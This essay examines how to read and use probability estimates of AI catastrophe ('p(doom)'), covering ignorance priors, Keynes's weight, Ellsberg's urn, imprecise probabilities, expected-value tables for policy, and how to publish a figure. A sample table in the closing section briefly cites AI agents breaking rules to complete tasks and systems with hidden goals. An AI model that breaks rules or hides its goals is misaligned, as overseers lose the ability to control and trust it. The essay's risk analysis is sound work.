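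Alexander thinks a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. For example, he might give a 0.001% chance that vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of excellent studies. He might give the same chance that drinking monkey blood causes it, because nobody has ever suggested this and it would be weird if it were true.

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani reply in a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, that it is "insane" for 50% to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea. They reject credences that Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, describes as unconstrained by any data, real or simulated. He thinks such a number only measures how confident the speaker feels. They aren't arguing that all probabilities are frequencies.

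Masrani's example is the philosopher Toby Ord, who started from the expert community's view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. Nobody would learn anything, because anyone can defend any number this way.

This is a good objection to a bare number from a stranger, but a weaker one against Ord, who was reporting a view that many researchers held. Their view is evidence if they would probably have said something else if the facts about AI were different, whereas the made-up expert would say 0.00001% regardless of the facts.

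Masrani thinks people should make decisions by inventing options and criticising them until one survives. He once favoured doing nothing about the risk from AI, but critics, including Yudkowsky and Alexander, persuaded him that this was wrong. So someone can reject p(doom) entirely and still take the danger seriously. But criticising an option usually involves some judgement of what is likely. In an example he discusses, a president learns that an alien spacecraft is approaching and dismisses the idea of putting banana plantations on alert, because it wouldn't accomplish anything. The president doesn't need a percentage to decide this, but he does need to think an attack on the plantations is less likely than other kinds of attack.

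Narayanan and Kapoor object to probability estimates of existential risk from AI because they think there are no adequate grounds for them, and they call such estimates "pseudo-quantification". They accept in principle that one-off events can be given probabilities. They also accept that any case for existential risk must be partly speculative, since waiting for concrete evidence might mean waiting too long.

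### If you knew nothing at all

Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If we give her two possibilities, that AI causes a catastrophe or that it doesn't, she has no reason to favour either, so 50% follows. But her answer changes if we divide the possibilities differently. If we list three, that AI kills everyone, that it leaves people alive but permanently powerless, or that it does neither, she gives each a third, which puts catastrophe at 67%. If we instead divide the good outcomes into a future much like the present and a far better one, catastrophe gets 33%.

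She has learned nothing about AI between these answers. She is following the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if you have no reason to prefer one. Its results depend on how someone lists the possibilities.

The same problem affects quantities. Suppose she knows only that AI's abilities will double at a steady rate, with each doubling taking between one and four years. If she treats every length of time in that range as equally likely, there is a one in three chance that doubling takes less than two years. She could also express the range as a rate, from a quarter of a doubling to one doubling per year. If she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance becomes two in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate models, where scientists can describe the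 same process by how long ice stays in a cloud or by how fast it falls.

Alexander's own example avoids the problem. He imagines a process with two groups of outcomes and labels one "heads" without telling you which. Swapping the labels wouldn't change what you know, so 50% is right. But "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" can't be swapped this way, and ignorance alone doesn't make them equally likely.

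His broader position survives, because he doesn't think anyone is this ignorant. He starts from the record of past technologies and raises his estimate because AI seems more dangerous than a typical invention. But the result still depends on which group AI belongs to, since people have no experience of sharing the world with something more capable than themselves.

The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* uses poker to illustrate the problem. A player who knows the rules and the deck can usefully estimate the chance that an opponent has a particular hand. Someone who has never heard of a card game should find out what everyone is doing before estimating anything. Readers know more about AI than this person knows about poker, but they may still be unaware of some of the ways the future could go.

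Ignorance about a risk doesn't justify choosing a number because it sounds modest. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows almost nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. There is no such estimate for AI, but a reader who says 5% only because she doesn't want to seem overconfident is reasoning as Ed did. A reader who says one in a million because extinction sounds far-fetched makes a similar mistake, but her number will be too low whenever the danger is real.

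### Two people who both say 50%

The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they don't. In a 1921 book, he observed that a champagne maker can treat burst bottles as an ordinary cost because the proportion that burst hardly changes. A new kind of business may have no such proportion to go by. The newsletter Hegemon applies this distinction to the estimates of AI risk that circulated in September 2026. It argues that treating them like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision, but that the numbers are acceptable if everyone understands that they express personal confidence.

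In the same year as Knight's book, John Maynard Keynes distinguished a claim's probability from the amount of evidence bearing on it, which he called *weight*. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose you have seen a coin land heads on 50 of 100 tosses, while a friend has a coin that may be biased and that nobody has tossed. You might both put the chance of heads at 50%, but your figure has far more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Keynes also held that some arguments have no probability that anyone can express as a number.

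Many people care about this difference when they bet. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. You win a prize if you bet correctly on the colour of one marble drawn at random. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. When they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "blue or yellow", many of the same people choose "blue or yellow", because they know it covers exactly 60 marbles.

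No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely than blue, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that blue is more likely than red, since yellow appears in both options. People may dislike unknown odds, or, as some economists have suggested, they may suspect that whoever offers such a bet has rigged the urn.

Someone who uses single numbers can still describe part of the difference between the two coins in terms of *resilience*, which is how little a credence would move if new evidence arrived. Suppose you and your friend both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If your coin now lands heads again, you should move from 50% to about 50.5%, whereas your friend should move from 50% to 67% if the first toss of their coin lands heads.

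Two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% can differ in the same way. Leila thinks there is a 20% chance that controlling superintelligence is very hard and an 80% chance that it is fairly easy. She would put the risk at 46% in the first case and 1% in the second. Marcus thinks the risk is 10% either way, because he expects any disaster to come from political recklessness. If researchers settled how hard control is, Leila's estimate would move to 46% or 1%, and Marcus's wouldn't change. Interviewers who ask for a p(doom) could learn a lot by also asking what would change it.

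Resilience doesn't fully answer Ellsberg, though. It describes how your friend's credence would change after a toss, but it gives you no reason to prefer betting on your coin if both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads now.

### Deep uncertainty and three kinds of confidence

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines *deep uncertainty* as a state in which people don't know, or can't agree on, at least one of the following: which model describes the situation, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The book is about long-term policy, and its main example is sustainable development.

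AI catastrophe meets all three conditions. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about how to divide the argument into steps. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave his third step probabilities from 0.1% to 95%. People can also disagree about whether losing control to machines that treated everyone well would be a catastrophe.

People often say that a deeply uncertain estimate deserves "low confidence", but this phrase can mean several things. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, separates three of them. The first is how reliable the available evidence is, which the paper defines by how little a judgement depends on the analyst's prior. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because the CIA couldn't find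 the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack the reactor.

Most p(doom) estimates do badly on this measure. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating them, and they rely heavily on theory and personal judgement. Even plentiful data about smaller disasters might not help much. titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends its trend to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a chance of three in a billion over 50 years. But the trend only covers attacks with death tolls up to about a thousand times the smallest, and extinction would kill another ten million times as many people. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

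The second kind of confidence depends on how far reasonable people disagree. The head of the CIA team searching for bin Laden thought there was a 95% chance that bin Laden was in the compound, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell said that the team had had recent successes, while he remembered how wrong the agency had been about Iraq's weapons. That explanation was more useful than an average of the two numbers. Estimates of AI risk differ far more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds p(doom) from four separate probabilities, finds no expert estimates for any of them, and declines to predict the total.

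The third kind is how much an estimate is likely to change with further study in the time available. This can differ from the other two. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030. Any answer is largely speculation and people will disagree about it, but another year of research probably wouldn't change it much. In autumn 2010, Obama asked for more evidence about the compound. By the following spring, his officials had run out of ways to get it and bin Laden might have left at any time, so there was little reason to keep waiting.

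P(doom) is harder to assess on this measure. The sceptics and worried experts in the adversarial collaboration expected that even the answers to their best questions would close little of the gap between them by 2030. But individuals sometimes change their estimates quickly. Carlsmith's rose from 5% to above 10% in about a year.

Friedman and Zeckhauser found that all three kinds of confidence affected how national security professionals judged a proposed action. They gave 223 professionals imaginary cases, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building, and varied what they said about each kind. Someone who dismisses p(doom) as a "low-confidence" estimate should therefore say which kind of confidence they mean, because poor evidence is a reason to distrust the number but not to expect a better one soon.

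### Using a range

A reader could give a range instead of one number. This is the simplest kind of *imprecise probability*, which represents someone's belief by a set of credences. Philosophers compare the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence compatible with the evidence, and the range runs from the lowest credence to the highest. Every member updates on new evidence in the usual way.

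Suppose a reader's range for AI catastrophe is 0.1% to 20%, and she finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The lowest member's odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, which is about 1%. The highest member's go from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, which is about 71%. This is what happens if she keeps finding separate pieces of evidence of the same strength:

| Pieces of evidence | Lowest | Highest | Gap in percentage points |
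|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 9% | 96% | 87 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.96% | 9 |

The first piece of evidence raises both ends of the range and more than triples the gap between them in percentage points, though the highest odds are always about 250 times the lowest. The gap shrinks only once the evidence is strong enough to make even the lowest probability worrying. Reassuring evidence would narrow it immediately, since one piece with a likelihood ratio of one tenth would leave the reader with a range of 0.01% to 2.4%.

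The main argument for ranges is that they don't claim more than the evidence supports. Few people who say 10% could explain why they didn't say 11%. A range also distinguishes the two coins, since the coin tossed 100 times gets 50% or very close to it, while the untested coin can get a range as wide as 0% to 100%. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly one third and that of blue ranges from zero to two thirds, so someone can prefer to bet on red without contradicting herself.

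Combining precise estimates can also produce a range. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at exactly 50% and the chance that it is hard to control at exactly 40%, but has no idea whether the two are related. The chance of both could be anything from zero to 40%. Multiplying the estimates gives 20%, but this assumes that the two are unrelated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument, about combining the views of a group. Suppose one expert gives each of two claims a probability of one third, another gives each two thirds, and both think the claims are unrelated. Averaging their answers puts each claim at 50% and the chance of both at about 28%. If the claims were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%, so the average implies a connection that neither expert believes in. Keeping both sets of answers avoids this.

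### When a range stops someone from learning

A reader who wants to be completely open-minded might choose a range of probabilities from 0 to 1, but evidence will never narrow it. The probabilities at 0 and 1 stay where they are whatever happens, and those in between move but still fill the range. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, for example, a starting probability of 9% becomes about 50%, and lower and higher starting probabilities cover the rest. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

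Defenders of ranges reasonably answer that people are almost never this ignorant, and that slightly narrower ranges do allow learning, though it can be very slow. If the lowest member starts at one in a billion, it takes nine pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 to raise it to 50%. Some philosophers have proposed removing members that assigned very low probabilities to what then happened, but they would need a rule for when to do so. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem can also arise with ranges narrower than 0 to 1.

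New information can even turn a precise credence into a range. Suppose a friend knows whether a claim is true and you have no idea. She writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its opposite on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the original markings. Before she tosses the coin, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. You then see the claim land face up. The coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. Seeing the opposite claim would have had the same effect. This effect, called *dilation*, seems strange because you could have predicted that the toss would leave you less sure.

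A range can also fail to settle a choice. The philosopher Adam Elga considers two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. If the probability of heads is given as a range from 0 to 1, the average value of each bet could be anything from −£10 to £15, so it seems reasonable to refuse either. But taking both bets guarantees a gain of £5, which someone who refuses both gives up. Elga originally concluded that credences should be precise. Other philosophers then found a rule for choosing with ranges that forbids refusing both bets. Elga accepted the correction, though the rule has odd results in other cases.

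Friedman and Zeckhauser raise a more practical objection in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, arguing that anyone with a range can always condense it into a single number, and that the single number is clearer. Obama complained that the estimates he heard about bin Laden, which ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, were confusing.

This works if the person can say how likely each part of the range is. If our reader thinks every value between 0.1% and 20% is equally likely to be right, her single number is about 10%. If she gives equal weight to each doubling, so that 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as 10% to 20%, it is about 3.8%. If she has no reason to prefer either weighting, she faces the visitor's problem again. She may still have to pick one to make a decision, but I think she should also give the range when she tells others what she believes.

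### What uncertainty does to persuasion

If this reader hears an author say 10%, she has no reason to call the figure absurd, since it is already within her range, but she doesn't have to adopt it. If the author is 1.6 times as likely to say 10% when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, as in the earlier example with invented figures, her range moves only from 0.1–20% to about 0.16–29%.

The author could do more by showing that one end of her range rests on a mistake. Perhaps she included 0.1% only because she thought people could always switch off a dangerous AI. If the author convinces her that this is wrong, and she has no other reason to go below 2%, her range narrows to 2–20%. A sceptic might instead show her that the 20% depends on an unrealistic assumption about how fast AI will improve itself. Arguments like these can narrow her range much more than another expert's percentage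 can, because they give her reasons to rule out some of the probabilities in it.

Deep uncertainty doesn't support a confident low estimate. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but asks whether this also undermines their claim that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. He doesn't see how anyone so uncertain could be confident of that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their claim rests on what such policies would do and needs no forecast of extinction. But they would then need evidence about the policies, which the unreliability of other people's forecasts doesn't provide.

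Someone who says that nobody can estimate the risk, and then treats it as zero, has kept only the lowest estimate in the range. Huang may have good reasons to say there is virtually no chance of catastrophe by 2030, such as the limits of current systems or the short deadline, but the lack of data doesn't support his claim. It doesn't support Hinton's remark that 1% would be very foolish, either. To persuade a reader who still considers 1% plausible, Hinton needs to explain what he knows about AI that rules it out.

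## What a stated probability can support in a decision

People often have to act before anyone has settled whether a risk is 1% or 10%. Governments are already deciding whether to require AI companies to test their models, limit what the companies can release, or leave them alone, and people on all sides of the argument cite p(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on these figures at all. In AI as Normal Technology, they say that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give reasons, because listeners can ignore the odds. But people can't opt out of a law, so a government that restricts them owes them an explanation, which the forecaster has to supply. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction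 on open releases of AI models, which would burden everyone who benefits from open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any forecaster can explain a probability of human extinction from AI well enough. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases, but nobody understands AI well enough to have one. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, can give a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons given by forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet to make computers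 run faster and accidentally killing everyone.

They want policymakers to recognise that probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk, unlike most forecasts, don't come from a tested method. They don't object to academic research on these estimates or to companies using them. In the preface to the 2026 reissue in AI as Normal Technology, they add that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone, and that they aren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities.

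### Replies and the burden of proof

Forecasters reply that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, without saying by how much. People are easier to hold to account when they give explicit numbers. On Metaculus, for example, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded 13 days later.

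Contradictions are also easier to notice when people give numbers instead of only saying "very unlikely". For example, someone's current estimate may be too low to fit the estimates they expect to give later.

Being able to hold forecasters accountable is a good reason for governments to want forecasts of invasions and cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason to rely on p(doom), because nobody could grade a forecast of extinction that came true.

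Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why estimates might be too high, but set aside the reasons they might be too low. In a footnote, they explain that people use high estimates to argue for restrictions on freedom, so "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". They are right that someone who wants a ban should expect hard questions, but deciding who has to answer them doesn't change how likely a catastrophe is. A government that corrects only for exaggerated risks will underestimate the danger.

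It is also unclear why only people who want restrictions should have to justify their position. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz doubts the forecasts of extinction, but points out that the people carrying most of the risk aren't making the decisions. Those people can reasonably ask AI companies for a justification too.

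Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses the atomic bomb to argue that people who warn of catastrophe need strong evidence. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. But the example supports putting the burden of proof on developers at least as well, since the people building the bomb did the calculation.

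AI companies have no comparable physics to rely on. Probably neither they nor their critics could prove whether superintelligence would be safe, so a demand for proof would favor whichever side didn't have to provide it. It seems better to compare what happens if each side is wrong, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

### When the exact figure matters

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 10,000 units. It is worth paying for if

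p × ½ × 10,000 > 1, or p > 0.02%

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects a benefit of 50 units, and someone at 10% expects 500, so they can agree on the measure without settling their dispute. Someone at 0.001% expects only 0.05 units and should reject it.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, argues that it matters little where the risk lies between 1% and 99%, because even 1% would make AI the most important existential risk. In a reply, someone who works on setting priorities says they would rather have reliable estimates than billions of dollars to spend on reducing the risk. Such estimates would help companies and governments decide whether to race for powerful AI and how long to delay releases for testing. Both views can be right, because some measures cost far more than others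 or create their own dangers.

If the measure cost 200 units instead of 1, it would be worthwhile only above 4%, so people at 1% and 10% would disagree about it. They could also disagree about a low-cost measure if it created a new risk. For example, a pause in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. If a measure that cost 1 unit halved the original risk but added a 0.5% chance of an equally bad disaster, it would be worthwhile only above about 1%.

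This table shows each measure's expected benefit minus its cost, in units:

| Measure | Risk of 0.001% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, halves the risk | −1 | 49 | 499 |
| Costs 200, halves the risk | −200 | −150 | 300 |
| Costs 1, halves the risk, adds a 0.5% risk | −51 | −1 | 449 |
| Costs 1, cuts the risk by a tenth, prevents 3 units of everyday harm | 2 | 12 | 102 |

Only the last measure is *robust*, meaning it does reasonably well across the whole range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies like this, which help even if the existential risk is negligible. In their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say that governments would be spending far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks even if superintelligence never arrived. They cite a 2019 report that estimated adequate pandemic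 preparedness would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries.

These policies are a good start but may not be enough. In the table, the robust measure would reduce a 10% risk only to 9%, so someone who thinks the risk might be 10% has good reason to want the first measure as well. Englander, who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways, also asks in his comment on AI as Normal Technology whether policies should have to be helpful if the risk is high.

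The calculation also depends on whether a measure works. If the first measure had only a 1% chance of halving the risk, and otherwise did nothing, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2%. Even a perfectly accurate p(doom) therefore wouldn't show a government which measure to choose, because the government would also need to estimate how far each measure would change the risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a similar omission by planners at a mainframe company. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would want mainframes or laptops.

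Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a large enough loss can determine the result of the calculation, even when its probability is tiny. If the loss is 10 million units instead of 10,000, because the catastrophe also prevents future generations from existing, the first measure is worthwhile at any probability above 0.00002%, which is Thorstad's estimate. If the loss is infinite, any measure with the slightest chance of helping seems worthwhile, but so does its opposite, which might also help, so the calculation gives no guidance. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs any sacrifice.

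A large expected loss, such as that from a 1% risk to billions of lives, shows only that reducing the risk would be valuable. Critics object to calculating expected loss even when the loss is finite, because the result could seem to justify stopping AI development. But supporters of a halt would still have to show that it would reduce the risk and wouldn't do comparable harm.

### How much risk would a planner accept?

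*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for much faster economic growth. In its model, a planner acting for all of humanity chooses between two options. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, AI either kills everyone immediately or makes consumption grow by 30% a year.

In the main example, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. That threshold is lower than even the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. That median also covers futures in which no AI takes over, so their estimate for a future in which one does should be higher.

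But the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The paper measures this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1.5 in the main example. With a coefficient of 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%, but with a coefficient of 2, the limit is about one in 87,000.

The limit changes so much because any coefficient above 1 puts a ceiling on how good life can get. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, which puts their well-being at 99.5% of the ceiling. Even unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%, so the planner has almost no reason to gamble. If people today consumed only 100 times that level, the acceptable risk would rise to about 6%. The planner would also accept more risk if AI could cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Anyone using the 0.28% figure should therefore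 examine the assumptions behind it about the value of wealth as closely as any p(doom).

The paper also estimates that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk of extinction, even with a coefficient of 1 and only a 1% chance of extinction immediately and a 1% chance 50 years later. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. This seems likely if the risks are that high, but the calculation doesn't show how much any particular research programme would reduce them.

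### Forecasts that assume precautions

A reader points out in another comment on AI as Normal Technology that a forecast can be low because people expect to prevent the disaster. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, someone who was sure that a mission to divert it would work could put the risk of extinction near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason.

A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 2.9% because she is 90% sure that governments will require strict testing of AI, and thinks the risk is 1% if they do and 20% if they don't. If a minister uses her 2.9% figure to decide that testing is unnecessary, the risk rises to 20% by her estimate. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* makes the same objection to using optimistic forecasts to argue against regulation.

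A high estimate can hide how much action could reduce the risk. *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the risk at about 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the possibility that the US government will prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. On this view, government action could make an enormous difference even though the estimated risk is high.

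A government deciding whether to require AI testing needs only to compare the future with that requirement and the future without it. The reader who gave the asteroid example therefore goes too far when he concludes that probabilities are useless for AI risk because AI has no clear baseline without precautions. He argues that the baseline is unclear because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

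A request to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without a testing law has to be worded carefully, because whether the law passes can itself be evidence about the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without the law and 20% with it. If AI is easy to control, the risk is 1% without the law and 0.5% with it. The law halves the risk either way. But governments are more likely to pass it after frightening accidents, which are more likely if AI is hard to control, so there is an 80% chance that they pass it if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy.

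A forecaster who believes all this should put the risk at about 13.5% if she learns that governments have passed the law, and about 3% if she learns they haven't. The law looks harmful because its passage is evidence that AI is hard to control, much as hospitals can look dangerous because many people in them are ill. The government should ask her how much the law itself would change the risk.

### What people hear

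In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They said this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn those numbers back into vague fears. They would prefer a plain warning like the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, although they disagree with that statement.

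But Khan's example also shows why numbers are useful. If she had only called herself an optimist, few people would have guessed that she put the chance of disaster at 15%.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that journalists and the public treat Hubinger's 10% as an expert estimate. Since the figure isn't based on data, he thinks people who work at AI companies should explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

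*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains how an honest figure can still mislead. Most percentages people hear from experts, such as the odds of surviving an operation, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted he had guessed, you would be angry even if he had sincerely believed it. An AI researcher can reduce this problem by saying the figure is a personal judgement, but headlines will probably omit that qualification.

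The best defence of giving a number is that outsiders often don't know how worried insiders are. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking for a figure mainly because it leads naturally to the question "why?". This seems right, but the post also claims that people who say less than 1% probably don't know the arguments, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration still said 0.12% after spending weeks studying them.

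### What to publish with a figure

Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasters should explain their process and evidence. An author could give readers most of what they need in a few lines:

| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the death of every human |
| Deadline | The end of 2036 |
| Estimate | 6% |
| Conditions | There is a 40% chance of superintelligence by then, and no risk without it. If it arrives, the risk is 20%, or 10% with a law requiring outside testing. I think there is a 50% chance of such a law, and these figures describe what the law itself would do |
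| Prior | 2%, before I studied the subject |
| Main evidence | AI agents have broken rules to complete tasks, and nobody knows how to check the goals of a system more capable than people |
| What would change it | I see a 40% chance that researchers will have a reliable test for hidden goals by 2030. My estimate would then fall to 3%, and otherwise it would rise to 8% |

A reader can use the author's estimate even if he disagrees with part of it. By her figures, the testing law would lower the overall risk from 8% to 4%, which is worth 400 units if the catastrophe would be a loss of 10,000 units. If the reader thinks the chance of superintelligence by 2036 is only 10% but accepts her other figures, the law would lower the risk from 2% to 1% and be worth 100 units. Both would support the law if it cost 50 units. If it cost 200, only the author would, and they would know that they disagreed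 about when superintelligence will arrive.
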